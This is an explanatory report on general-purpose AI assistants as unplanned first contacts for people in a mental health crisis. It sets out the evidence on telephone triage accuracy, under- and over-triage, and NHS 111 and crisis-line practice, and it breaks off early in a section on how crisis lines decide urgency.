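# AI assistants as unplanned first contacts in a mental health crisis, and what telephone triage teaches about escalation

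## What is triage, and how have AI assistants become a first contact in a crisis?

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and from whom. Hospitals do it when patients arrive at the emergency department. Health services have also done it by telephone for decades, using nurses or trained call handlers who can rely only on what the caller says. Some callers are in a mental health crisis, which means they are too distressed to cope, and they often have thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The nurse or handler has to decide whether such a caller might need an ambulance within minutes or a calm conversation and an appointment next week.

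Many people now describe the same state to a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was built for any task and not as a health service. Whatever the assistant replies is in effect a triage decision, because it treats the matter as urgent if it gives an emergency number and as not urgent if it carries on chatting. No health service assigned this work to the assistants, and the record of telephone triage is probably the closest thing to a guide for it.

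Triage can go wrong in two ways. Under-triage is judging a case less urgent than it is, and over-triage is judging it more urgent than it is. In an invented example, 100 people ring a helpline one evening and 10 of them need urgent help.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler flags as urgent | 8 | 18 (over-triage) | 26 |
| Handler does not flag | 2 (under-triage) | 72 | 74 |
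| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the handler flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that the handler leaves unflagged, here 72 of 90, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent, here 8 of 26, or 31%. A more cautious handler might catch the two missed callers, but would normally raise more than the current 18 false alarms.

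The positive predictive value is 31% because few of the callers were urgent, and it does not mean that the handler was careless. If 50 of the 100 callers had been urgent, a handler with the same sensitivity and specificity would have flagged 40 of them and 10 of the others, for a positive predictive value of 80%. The table also requires knowing which callers were truly urgent, which researchers have to determine afterwards from expert review or from what happened to the caller.

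### A triage call from greeting to advice

*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a national study of Dutch out-of-hours centres, divides a triage call into two phases. The handler gathers information, then decides how urgent the problem is and what care it needs. Swedish telephone nurses use a five-phase dialogue, and *The telephone nursing dialogue process* (Gustafsson and Wahlberg, 2023) traced its scientific basis through 62 articles. Calls to NHS 111, the National Health Service's line for urgent problems in England, are a convenient example of triage.

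According to the NHS, the adviser first asks who is calling, from where, and why, and whether the call is about the caller or somebody else. The adviser, who is usually not a clinician, reads questions from NHS Pathways, a set of linked algorithms in which the answers determine what comes next. NHS England's *How it works* explains that the questions follow a clinical hierarchy, starting with life-threatening possibilities. If an answer points to one of these, an ambulance can be sent before the adviser reaches the less urgent questions. The algorithms are based on symptoms and, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways clinical enquiries management process*, do not attempt a diagnosis. They end in a "disposition", a level of care with a time limit, such as contact with a primary care service within six hours.

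Most calls do not lead to an ambulance. In the January 2025 figures in Nuffield Trust's *NHS 111*, 39% of dispositions were to contact primary care, 17% to attend an emergency service such as A&E, and 13% to look after oneself at home, while 11% of calls led to an ambulance. The adviser can also arrange for a nurse to ring back. Good practice is to end the call with safety-netting, which means telling the caller which changes should make them seek help sooner, and how. This helps protect against under-triage, because the caller knows what to watch for if the handler has misjudged the case.

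### What the telephone line has and the assistant usually lacks

The telephone service has a mandate. NHS England's *NHS Pathways* states that the Department for Health and Social Care owns the system and a directorate of NHS England delivers it, so somebody has a duty to answer calls and is accountable for them afterwards. General-purpose chatbots have no such mandate. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) notes that companies do not market them as healthcare technology and nobody regulates them as such.

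Telephone triage also has a protocol and staff trained to use it. Assistants have something that partly resembles a protocol. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and drew on more than 170 clinicians in the wider effort. But a guide to good replies differs from a fixed order of questions that starts with immediate danger. Assistants also normally have no colleague on hand to help. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) hosts the group that oversees NHS Pathways. According to RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, the system supports over 15 million calls a year, with clinicians who can advise the call handler or take over the call.

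The caller's location and telephone number matter most when a conversation breaks off, because the handler can use them to ring back or send an ambulance. An assistant does not usually start by asking where the user is, and if the user stops typing, there is generally nobody to telephone them. Police or a crisis team can visit a person to check that they are safe, which is called a welfare check, but only if someone tells them whom to visit. In August 2025, OpenAI stated in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, and gave users' privacy as the reason.

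These gaps limit what an assistant can do once it has judged a case urgent. Escalation is any step that moves a person towards more urgent or more human help, from a direct safety question to an emergency call. One form is referral, which means advising the person to contact someone or a service outside the conversation. Another is handover, which connects the person to a human who already knows why they need help. NHS 111 can hand over within the same call, but an assistant can usually only refer, which leaves the person in crisis to dial, wait and explain everything again.

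A triage system can also store each question and answer with the urgency code the operator reached, so that a reviewer can audit the call by comparing the code with a clinician's later judgement. The full record matters because, as the Dutch study shows, a handler may reach an acceptable outcome by chance, which a review of outcomes alone would miss. AI companies also hold transcripts, but usually no outside clinical body is responsible for reviewing them.

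OpenAI has partly closed some of these gaps. Its "safety summaries", developed with mental health professionals, are a limited record that carries relevant context from earlier conversations into later ones. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* describes Trusted Contact, a feature that lets an adult user nominate one person whom the company may notify. Trained staff review each case first, aiming to do so in under an hour. This adds human judgement, but only for users who set the feature up beforehand and whose nominee accepted. An hour is also a long time for someone judged to be at imminent risk, meaning they may act on suicidal intent very soon unless someone intervenes.

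### Why "unplanned"

Developers did not build these assistants for mental health support, and people mostly use them for other things. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, writing and information-seeking each made up between a fifth and a third of the total. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a similar order among American adults. It found that 42% use chatbots to search for information and 10% use them for emotional support, while 38% of employed adults use them for work tasks.

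The user has not chosen a health service either, whereas someone who dials 111 has already decided that something is wrong and that they should contact one. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) describes people who move from practical questions to emotional ones in the same familiar tool, without searching separately for help. In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 276 members of the public who used chatbots for mental health support gave their reasons, and the most common was constant availability (70.3%). Another 38.4% said they used chatbots for everything, including this, while only 2.9% had followed someone's advice to use one. None of them named Woebot or Wysa, two chatbots designed for mental health, although neither is available in Dutch.

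AI assistants took on the role of first contact in a crisis without anyone planning it, but it would be wrong to call the role unforeseen. By October 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling", and was training its models for such conversations. The title of one policy brief, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, describes the resulting position.

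### How many people

The best-known figure comes from the same OpenAI publication, dated 27 October 2025, which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put this at 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised the user count to more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence estimate. NPR applied the old rate to the new total and got over 1.35 million, which assumes the rate has not changed.

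The 0.15% estimate counts explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is narrower than many reports of it suggest. Clinicians distinguish passive suicidal ideation, wishing to be dead, from active suicidal ideation, thinking of killing oneself. The estimate probably leaves out most people who express only a wish to be dead. It also does not measure imminent risk. A separate OpenAI figure, 0.05% of messages, includes implicit signs and ideation without a plan, but it counts messages rather than people. The 0.15% figure is weekly, and multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly figure because the same person may be counted in more than one week.

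Something this rare is hard to measure reliably. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers might change materially. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%.

The rarity of these cases also makes positive predictive value a problem again. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 weekly users show signs of planning or intent. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than the handler in the table, would find about 149 of them. It would also flag roughly 1,000 of the other 99,850 users, so only about one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote that compares the task to testing for a rare disease. The problem is less severe for a telephone line because its callers have selected themselves, whereas an assistant has to find the same people among users asking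 for recipes or spreadsheet formulas.

Surveys measure a broader group, people who have ever turned to a chatbot for support or advice, and their results vary widely. Pew's 10% covers all American adults, surveyed in February 2026; among those under 30, the figure was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for help with mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Euronews (2026) reported the highest of these figures, that more than six in ten people seek mental health advice through AI, from a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the pollster Ipsos.

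Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Some surveys cover all adults and others only AI users, and "emotional support" is a narrower thing to report than "advice". *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also attributes the spread to sampling and definitions. Pew's figure looks like the safest lower bound for adults, because its survey was not limited to people who already use AI.

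The firmest number for young people comes from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel and asked whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% had, compared with 13.1% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. Of those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly. Being nervous or stressed is much less serious than being in crisis, and none of these surveys measures how many people in a crisis went to a chatbot first.

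### First service, or first listener

"First contact" can mean the first service a person reaches or the first listener they tell. The evidence is much stronger for the second meaning, because many of the people concerned already receive care.

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. Of all respondents, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both. Only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past 12 months, so the assistant was very unlikely to have been the first service for most of the sample. The recruitment method skews the sample toward people in care, since a recent diagnosis or treatment was one way to qualify. But the Belgian sample was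 similar, with 42.2% in psychological treatment at the time and another 39.9% in the past. McBain and colleagues also found that chatbot use was higher, at 27.7%, among young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health.

People in treatment may not tell their therapist that they talk to chatbots. Of the Belgian respondents then in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist or counsellor about their chatbot conversations. Among the young Americans who used chatbots for advice, 63.3% had told nobody that they did so. Neither figure shows that people hid their distress, since a patient can discuss it with a therapist without mentioning a chatbot. But some people do confide only in a chatbot. NPR reported that a 29-year-old woman told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

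The two meanings call for different help. A person with no care needs a way into it, and a telephone number may be a reasonable start. A person who already has a therapist probably has the number too, but there may be something they have not managed to say in therapy. A useful escalation for them could be help with telling the therapist, or a friend, tonight. The assistant usually cannot know which situation a person is in unless it asks.

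## How often does telephone triage get urgency wrong, and who is harmed?

Telephone triage services give safe advice to the great majority of callers, but do much worse with the few who are seriously ill. Most studies are too small to show how many of those seriously ill callers come to harm. The usual starting point is *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011), a systematic review of 34 studies of services that take calls when doctors' surgeries are shut. The reviewers counted a contact as unsafe if under-triage could have harmed the patient.

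| Type of contact | Studies | Share judged safe (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All real callers | 10 (4,934 contacts) | 97% (96.5–97.4%) |
| Real callers with highly urgent problems | 5 (1,266 contacts) | 89% (86.7–90.2%) |
| Simulated callers with high-risk problems | 10 | 46% (42.7–49.8%) |

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved a figure. These intervals understate the real uncertainty because the studies disagreed widely. The safe share ranged from 9% to 100% across the simulated-caller studies. One study of real callers covered only calls that staff had not forwarded to a doctor, and half of those were judged unsafe. Excluding that study raises the safe share for real callers from 97% to 98%, and excluding one poor result from the highly urgent group raises that group's share from 89% to 93%.

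The measure also counts over-triage as safe, so a handler who sent every caller to hospital would score 100%. Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017), in *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, assessed ten systematic reviews and gave this one only 3 out of 11 on AMSTAR, a checklist for the quality of reviews. They found no documented method for judging the quality of the studies it pooled.

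### Why the three figures differ

Case mix explains much of the gap. A handler can hardly under-triage someone with a minor complaint, so nearly every such call counts as safe. Suppose a service takes 1,000 calls, of which 50 are highly urgent. If its handlers deal safely with only 23 of those 50 (46%) but with all of the other 950, the service is still safe in 973 calls, or 97%. A service can therefore have an overall rate as high as the review's and still fail more than half of the people in danger.

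The two kinds of study also set the standard differently. In a simulated-caller study, researchers write the case and fix the right answer before the call, and any departure from it counts as an error. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, for example, actors rang 17 Dutch centres incognito, and researchers scored the handlers against standards agreed in advance. Real calls are messier, and a reviewer may accept several different decisions as reasonable.

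Studies of real calls are also prone to hindsight bias, because experts usually judge the calls afterwards. Huibers and colleagues point out that a problem that seemed highly urgent on the telephone often looks less urgent later, particularly in primary care. A reviewer who knows that the patient recovered may forgive a slow response. Presumably, reviewers can also judge a response too harshly when they know that the patient died.

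Huibers and colleagues lean towards the studies of real patients as more valid, though they grant that an actor's report may be more objective than a medical record. Their preference seems right for estimating what happens to a typical urgent caller, and 89% is the better guide to that. The 46% measures performance only on urgent cases that researchers designed to have one correct answer, and most of the simulated studies tested hospital emergency departments and urgent care settings, not dedicated telephone services. An actor may also sound less ill than a sick person. The lower figure still matters because it comes from the only design in which somebody knew the right answer at the time of the call.

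### Deaths, admissions and errors

Unsafe advice often does no harm because people ring again or go to hospital anyway, and most conditions worsen slowly enough for someone to correct the first decision. The review's evidence on harm itself is limited.

Six of its studies reported on deaths. Labarere and colleagues recorded one death after a call that ended in non-urgent advice, and Kempe and colleagues found none in two studies. Fourny and colleagues studied patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Hospital death rates did not differ whether or not the ambulance dispatcher's first decision was appropriate, but inappropriate decisions delayed the treatment that restores blood flow.

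Four studies found that between 0.2% and 5.2% of patients were admitted to hospital after a handler had referred them to too low a level of care. Labarere and colleagues also followed callers advised to see a primary care doctor during office hours, and found that the doctor sent 9.6% of them to an emergency department. About a third of callers advised to look after themselves saw a doctor anyway.

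Reported error rates vary almost a thousandfold, probably mostly because the studies counted different things. St George and colleagues found risk incidents in 0.023% of calls to a nurse line, none of which had a critical outcome. Killip and colleagues judged that 22% of calls to an out-of-hours service could have threatened the patient's safety, and that 3% involved potentially serious errors. Hildebrandt and colleagues came closer to measuring injury. Among calls that staff had not forwarded to a doctor, they found clinical harm in 2% and a risk of future harm in another 1%. A Dutch review of medical records from 2009 found safety incidents in 2.4% of out-of-hours contacts and traced a third of those incidents to telephone triage, which is about 0.8% of contacts.

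Studies of this size can easily miss rare disasters. The ten studies behind the 97% figure covered 4,934 contacts in total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that triage led to an avoidable death once in every 5,000 calls. The studies would then include about one such death on average, with a better than one-in-three chance of including none. A finding of "no deaths" in a small study therefore cannot rule out this rate, which would mean ten deaths a day at a service taking 50,000 calls a day, roughly the volume of NHS 111.

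### The two steps of NHS 111

In England, about half of the people who ring NHS 111 go through triage twice. The call handler passes them to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings back and assesses the problem again. Researchers call these two decisions primary and secondary triage. In most other countries, a clinician takes the first call.

The second step, a clinician's review, changes most of the call handlers' decisions. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) compared the two judgements for 98,946 calls. Clinicians downgraded 74% of them and upgraded 12%. Of the calls that handlers had marked for care within one hour, clinicians downgraded 92% and moved 17% to self-care. Of the calls marked for care within 24 hours, they moved 9% up to two hours or less. Some of those callers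 had presumably been waiting in too slow a queue.

A changed decision does not show whether the call handler or the clinician was right, so *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked the 98,946 calls to hospital records. The calls came from three providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. The handlers used software called NHS Pathways, and the 253 clinicians who carried out the second step used a different system, Odyssey. Within 24 hours of the clinician's decision, 20,745 patients (21.0%) had gone to an emergency department, become hospital inpatients, or both.

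### Working the two-hour threshold

The counts allow a direct comparison of the two steps at one cut-off. A call counts as flagged if the handler or clinician decided that the patient needed care within two hours. It counts as urgent if the patient visited an emergency department in the next 24 hours. By that test, 18,769 calls were urgent and 80,177 were not.

| Care within two hours | Call handlers | Clinicians |
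|---|---|---|
| Flagged, attended | 14,616 | 9,188 |
| Flagged, did not attend | 55,812 | 10,796 |
| Not flagged, attended | 4,153 | 9,581 |
| Not flagged, did not attend | 24,365 | 69,381 |
| Sensitivity | 77.9% | 49.0% |
| Specificity | 30.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The handlers' sensitivity is 14,616 divided by 18,769, and their specificity is 24,365 divided by 80,177. Their positive predictive value is 14,616 divided by the 70,428 calls they flagged. The figures in the clinicians' column are calculated the same way.

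At this cut-off, the handlers' flag did very little to predict who would attend an emergency department. Of all the patients in the study, 19.0% attended, compared with 20.8% of those the handlers flagged. Of those the clinicians flagged, 46.0% attended, but the clinicians missed just over half of the people who attended. The handlers flagged 5,428 more people who attended than the clinicians did, but also 45,016 more who did not, or about eight for each extra attender.

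The study covers only calls that handlers had passed to a clinician, so the handlers' column is not a fair measure of NHS 111 as a whole. It leaves out the callers they had sent straight to emergency care, who were probably the clearest emergencies, and those they had advised to look after themselves. The remaining calls are the uncertain cases, in which anyone would find it harder to tell urgent from non-urgent.

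Attendance is also an imperfect standard. If a nurse tells a caller to go to an emergency department and the caller goes, the study scores the nurse as correct, even if the patient didn't need to be there. This probably inflates the clinicians' accuracy more than the handlers', since the clinician spoke to the patient last. More than two-thirds of the attenders went home without being admitted, and Sexton and colleagues think many could probably have been treated in urgent or primary care. Other patients got worse after the call, or went to hospital about something else. The two-hour table also counts 1,976 patients as non-attenders although they were admitted directly to a hospital bed.

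The pattern is much the same when inpatient admission is the standard. Handlers had flagged 6,503 of the 7,931 patients who were admitted, a sensitivity of 82.0%, and clinicians had flagged 3,592, or 45.3%. Specificity was 29.8% for handlers and 82.0% for clinicians. Admission is a stricter test than attendance, though 59.3% of those admitted went home within a day.

A third check is the urgency that emergency department staff assigned on arrival. Staff put 3,003 patients in the two most urgent categories. Call handlers had marked 52.5% of these patients for care within one hour, but clinicians had marked only 23.2%. Clinician review removes many false alarms, but it also lowers the urgency of some patients who turn out to be very ill.

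How worrying under-triage is depends on the denominator. Sexton and colleagues defined potential under-triage as a clinician's decision that the patient could wait longer than six hours, followed by either an urgent category on arrival or an inpatient admission. Only 1.7% of all calls met this definition, but these patients made up 16.4% of patients in the two most urgent categories and 18.6% of inpatients. Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians generally downgrade calls without risking patient safety. That seems fair for the average call, but harder to accept for the patients who needed a hospital that day. Some of these cases were not mistakes, since 63.4% of the under-triaged inpatients left hospital within a day and a few had gone in for planned treatment.

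### A harder outcome

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by judging triage against outcomes that the advice does not cause. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) did this in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, which followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire and neighbouring areas during the first wave of the pandemic. They counted a call as truly urgent if the caller died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator, within 30 days, as 1,200 people (3%) did.

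Of the 1,200 people who died or needed organ support, handlers had sent an ambulance or arranged an urgent assessment for 890, a sensitivity of 74.2%. Specificity was 61.5%. Handlers had advised the other 310, about a quarter, to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment. These 310 were 1.3% of everyone who got such advice.

Thirty days is a long period over which to judge a single telephone call, and some of those 310 people may have been fairly well when they rang. Sensitivity rises to 81.4% for outcomes within three days. Marincowitz and colleagues note that the accuracy is similar to that of the tools emergency departments use to sort patients, and suggest it may be the best achievable without measurements such as pulse or oxygen level.

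### What over-triage costs

The 999 emergency service used a far more cautious threshold for callers with suspected COVID-19. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* reports that it sent an ambulance to 84.2% of them. Sensitivity for death or organ support was 95%, and specificity was 17.2%. A third of all callers received an ambulance, did not travel to hospital in it, and neither died nor needed organ support. Even so, 70 people who later died or needed organ support did not get an ambulance on their first call, though for some, such as people receiving end-of-life care at home, an ambulance may have been the wrong response.

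An unneeded ambulance does very little harm to the person who receives it, but nobody else can use it during that call. Huibers and colleagues therefore warn that over-triage can endanger patients by overloading a service and delaying treatment for others. They also mention overtreatment and medicalisation (people coming to see ordinary complaints as matters for a doctor). The studies here count false alarms much more carefully than these effects, and none measures how many patients were harmed because an ambulance or a bed was occupied.

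The trade-off in NHS 111 calls about COVID-19 shifted when the service updated its question sets in June 2020. The new versions included loss of taste or smell. Sensitivity rose from 73.2% to 85.7%, and specificity fell from 62.7% to 51.5%. The size of the gain in sensitivity is uncertain because the later period contained only 98 deaths or cases of organ support, and the mix of callers may have changed as the wave receded.

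Marincowitz and colleagues estimate that giving every caller an urgent response, instead of triaging them, would have required about 61 more ambulances or urgent assessments a day for each million residents of the region.

Sexton and colleagues judge the handlers' step not specific enough to use alone, because it would create avoidable work for emergency departments and ambulance crews. They also cite evidence that nurses under-triage less than GPs do but over-triage more. Perhaps people with less clinical training, or less authority to reassure, compensate by being cautious. This caution is tolerable if a clinician can correct a false alarm before it reaches a hospital, but without that second step the caller receives every false alarm uncorrected.

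### Whether callers follow the advice

A correct triage decision helps only if the caller acts on it. Lake and colleagues report two estimates, from earlier reviews, of how often callers follow the advice they are given. In one review, the share who did so ranged from 56% to 98% across studies, with a median of 77%. In the other, it was 62% overall. By type of advice, the median was 77% for self-care, 75% for urgent care and 66% for seeing a doctor. These figures are probably somewhat high, because both reviews included studies that relied on callers' own accounts, and callers report following advice slightly more often than providers' records suggest.

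Telephone triage gets fewer urgent callers to care than its sensitivity suggests, because some callers don't follow the advice. If a handler flags 8 of 10 urgent callers and three-quarters of those follow the advice, only 6 of the 10 reach urgent care because of the call. One or both of the callers the handler missed may still go on their own.

In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) analysed 3.6 million calls from Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017. Of the patients advised to look after themselves or to seek primary care, 11% went to an emergency department. According to Sexton and colleagues' summary of the study, emergency staff judged that 88% of those who went after self-care advice had urgent needs, and 37% were admitted to hospital. Many of these callers were apparently right to disregard the advice, although some may have deteriorated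 after the call. The summary also reports that fewer than 70% of the people whom NHS 111 referred to the ambulance service or told to go to an emergency department went to one.

One of the reviews that Lake and colleagues assessed found that whether callers followed triage advice depended on their expectations and on how well the nurse communicated. Another linked compliance to what callers had intended to do before ringing. Callers were least likely to follow advice to see a GP, perhaps because they have to make an appointment and wait, whereas an emergency department is open and self-care can start at once.

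### What the trials can show

Randomised trials avoid comparing groups of callers who were different to begin with, but there are few such trials. Lake and colleagues identified 127 separate papers in nine of the ten reviews they examined, and only nine of those papers were randomised controlled trials. The trials mostly compared one way of handling a call with another, such as a nurse on the telephone against a doctor.

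The results are mildly reassuring. Two trials of nurse telephone advice found no change in hospital admissions. Those trials and a third controlled study, which used a health assistant, all found small increases in emergency department visits that could have been due to chance. Four other studies compared telephone consultation with ordinary care. Two of them found more emergency visits, but only one increase was statistically significant.

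The sources conflict over deaths. Huibers and colleagues report that in a trial of nurse telephone consultation by Lattimer and colleagues, 0.9% of triaged patients died, against 0.8% of the others, and they call the difference significant. Lake and colleagues describe a trial, quite possibly the same one, that found no difference in deaths within seven days between calls handled by nurses and calls handled by doctors. The second account is more plausible, because a trial would need about 130,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 0.8% and 0.9%. For the same reason, a trial of ordinary size that finds no difference does not rule out a small one.

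Later reviews have not changed this picture much. Lake and colleagues concluded that telephone triage shows no major difference in safety from traditional care, but that the evidence on its quality and outcomes is not definitive. In *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare*, Haimi (2026) likewise reports that well-run nurse triage does not raise deaths or admissions. Haimi was the review's only author, did not formally assess the quality of the included studies, and mistakenly describes NHS 111 as nurse-led, so the review adds little evidence.

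Lake and colleagues also caution against using hospital visits as a measure of harm. A nurse who correctly tells a sick caller to go to hospital has succeeded, but a study that counts admissions as adverse events will record the visit as a failure. In Sexton and colleagues' study, the same visit counts in the clinician's favour. Neither convention is wrong, but anyone comparing figures across studies has to check which one each study uses.

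### Which calls go wrong

In Sexton and colleagues' study, the risk of potential under-triage, judged by later admission, depended more on the provider and clinician who took the call than on the caller. The study reports odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios for events this rare. The odds of potential under-triage were 5.6 times as high at the worst of the three providers as at the safest. Among individual clinicians, the highest odds were about 16 times the lowest, even after excluding the most extreme 5% of clinicians. All the clinicians used the same software, and the analysis adjusted for the patient's age, sex, deprivation and main symptom, as well as the time and length of the call.

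Some of that gap may reflect unrecorded differences between patients, or differences in how nearby hospitals decide whom to admit. But the 2023 study by Sexton and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency before any hospital was involved, so the decision evidently depends a great deal on the clinician, even with a shared protocol. Clinicians at the top of the range had 55 times the odds of choosing an urgent outcome as those at the bottom. Among the middle half of clinicians, the share of calls given an urgent outcome ranged from 38% to 70%.

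The time and length of the call mattered less. The odds of potential under-triage were 1.7 times as high for calls between midnight and 6 a.m. as for afternoon calls, and about 1.7 times as high for calls under five minutes as for calls lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Sexton and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have skipped some of the software's questions in very short calls. These figures come from judging under-triage by later admission. When the researchers judged it by the urgency that emergency staff assigned on arrival, short calls did not have higher odds, and the increase at night was small enough to be chance. It is reasonable to suspect that staff were tired or hurried, but the study did not measure either.

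Many of the patients who may have been harmed were young children. Under-fives accounted for 28.2% of the potentially under-triaged inpatients and 36.5% of the under-triaged patients in the most urgent categories. But they also account for about a fifth of all calls, and once the analysis adjusted for other factors, their age made little clear difference. The study detected no difference by deprivation.

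Among the adults with suspected COVID-19 who went on to die or need organ support, repeat callers were more likely to have received low-urgency advice. Compared with people who had contacted the service once, the odds were 1.8 times as high for those with two contacts and four times as high for those with three or more. Marincowitz and colleagues suggest that a repeat call deserves a more urgent response. Handlers also seem to have given too little weight to diabetes and too much to chronic lung disease, in line with early guidance based on experience of influenza.

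### How the conversation causes errors

Recordings of calls give some idea of what goes wrong between caller and handler. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, searched the 937,056 calls that Copenhagen's medical helpline received in 2014. They looked for callers the helpline had not sent to hospital, booked in or visited, but who rang the emergency number within two hours and went into hospital by ambulance. After exclusions, 327 calls (about 0.04%) met these criteria.

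The definition is too strict for 0.04% to be used as a rate of under-triage. It misses anyone who died at home, went to hospital by car, or waited three hours before ringing again. The researchers also excluded psychiatric calls. But the method identifies calls where something probably went wrong. Digestive problems were the most common diagnoses, at 24%, followed by circulatory problems at 19% and respiratory problems at 15%.

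The team then analysed 31 recordings concerning 19 of the patients. A recurring difficulty was that callers' accounts did not match textbook symptoms, which the team calls non-normative symptom description. An elderly woman with severe abdominal pain compared it to her past kidney stones. Her breathing was audibly affected, but the call handler thought she probably had a stomach infection and suggested a painkiller and bed rest. The handler had settled on this explanation early and stopped looking for others. When the woman later rang for an ambulance, the emergency service treated the call as one about chest pain.

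Some callers played down their symptoms. A middle-aged man with severe abdominal pain wondered aloud whether he had just eaten too much, and turned out to have a gallstone. Others were drunk or very distressed, or were calling about someone in another house whom the handler could not question directly. Handlers sometimes made things worse by being irritable or dismissive. When a caller reported a temperature, one handler said they would not believe a higher reading if the caller rang back in ten minutes.

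Even so, 21 of the 31 calls were rated acceptable on a scale of handlers' communication. A handler can be polite and orderly and still reach the wrong conclusion, and training in manner alone would not have prevented most of these errors. The study had no comparison group of correctly triaged calls, so it cannot show how often the same faults occur in them.

*Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2024) looks more widely at the causes, reviewing 62 studies, nearly half of them Swedish. Several of the problems are organisational. When queues grow, operators talk faster and more mechanically, and may decide on less information. Long shifts and night shifts tire them. Having colleagues nearby helps, because operators can discuss difficult calls with them.

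Operators value decision-support software because it helps them avoid forgetting important questions. But a fixed list of yes-or-no questions can stop callers from describing what is wrong, and operators said it made them feel passive and less attentive. Callers found some checklist questions irrelevant and impersonal. Open questions gave operators a broader picture, while closed questions helped them clarify details. When operators asked two questions in a row, callers tended to answer only the second. Asking what the caller was worried about often brought out information that the standard questions had missed.

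Most of this evidence comes from interviews with operators and callers, so it can suggest how errors arise but can't show how many errors each cause produces. It is consistent with the statistical finding that clinicians using the same software reach very different decisions.

Operators say that some people who call about mental illness exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down, which leaves the operators sceptical of what they hear. *Correction* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2026) restored this passage to the review after it was accidentally omitted. Callers with a mental health problem often feel ashamed and hide the real reason for the call behind vague physical complaints. The operators found these conversations long, difficult and emotionally draining, and had become more reluctant to take them on.

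## How do mental health lines and crisis lines decide who needs urgent help?

Two kinds of telephone service specialise in the mental health calls that general operators find draining. A clinical mental health triage line belongs to a psychiatric service, and its staff decide whether the service should see the caller and how soon. A crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom, offers a conversation to anyone in distress, and for many callers that conversation is most of the help they get.

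The Victorian Department of Health's *Statewide mental health triage scale* (2010) describes how clinical mental health lines work in the Australian state of Victoria. Its guidelines reserve triage for experienced mental health practitioners, who may have to decide quickly, with very little information, about a caller who is angry or confused. Clinicians ask about health, social circumstances, and alcohol and drug use. They sometimes speak to relatives and other services before deciding, so it is hard for a caller to stay anonymous. Because clinicians cannot see the caller, under the guidelines they should arrange a face-to-face assessment when in doubt. If another service would suit the caller better, the clinician should, where appropriate, contact it on the caller's behalf.

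People can use a crisis line without a diagnosis, and these lines have a long tradition of anonymity. The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 local centres that people can call, text or message online at any hour. Volunteers answer some of the calls. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) covered 12 centres, only four of which relied entirely on paid staff.

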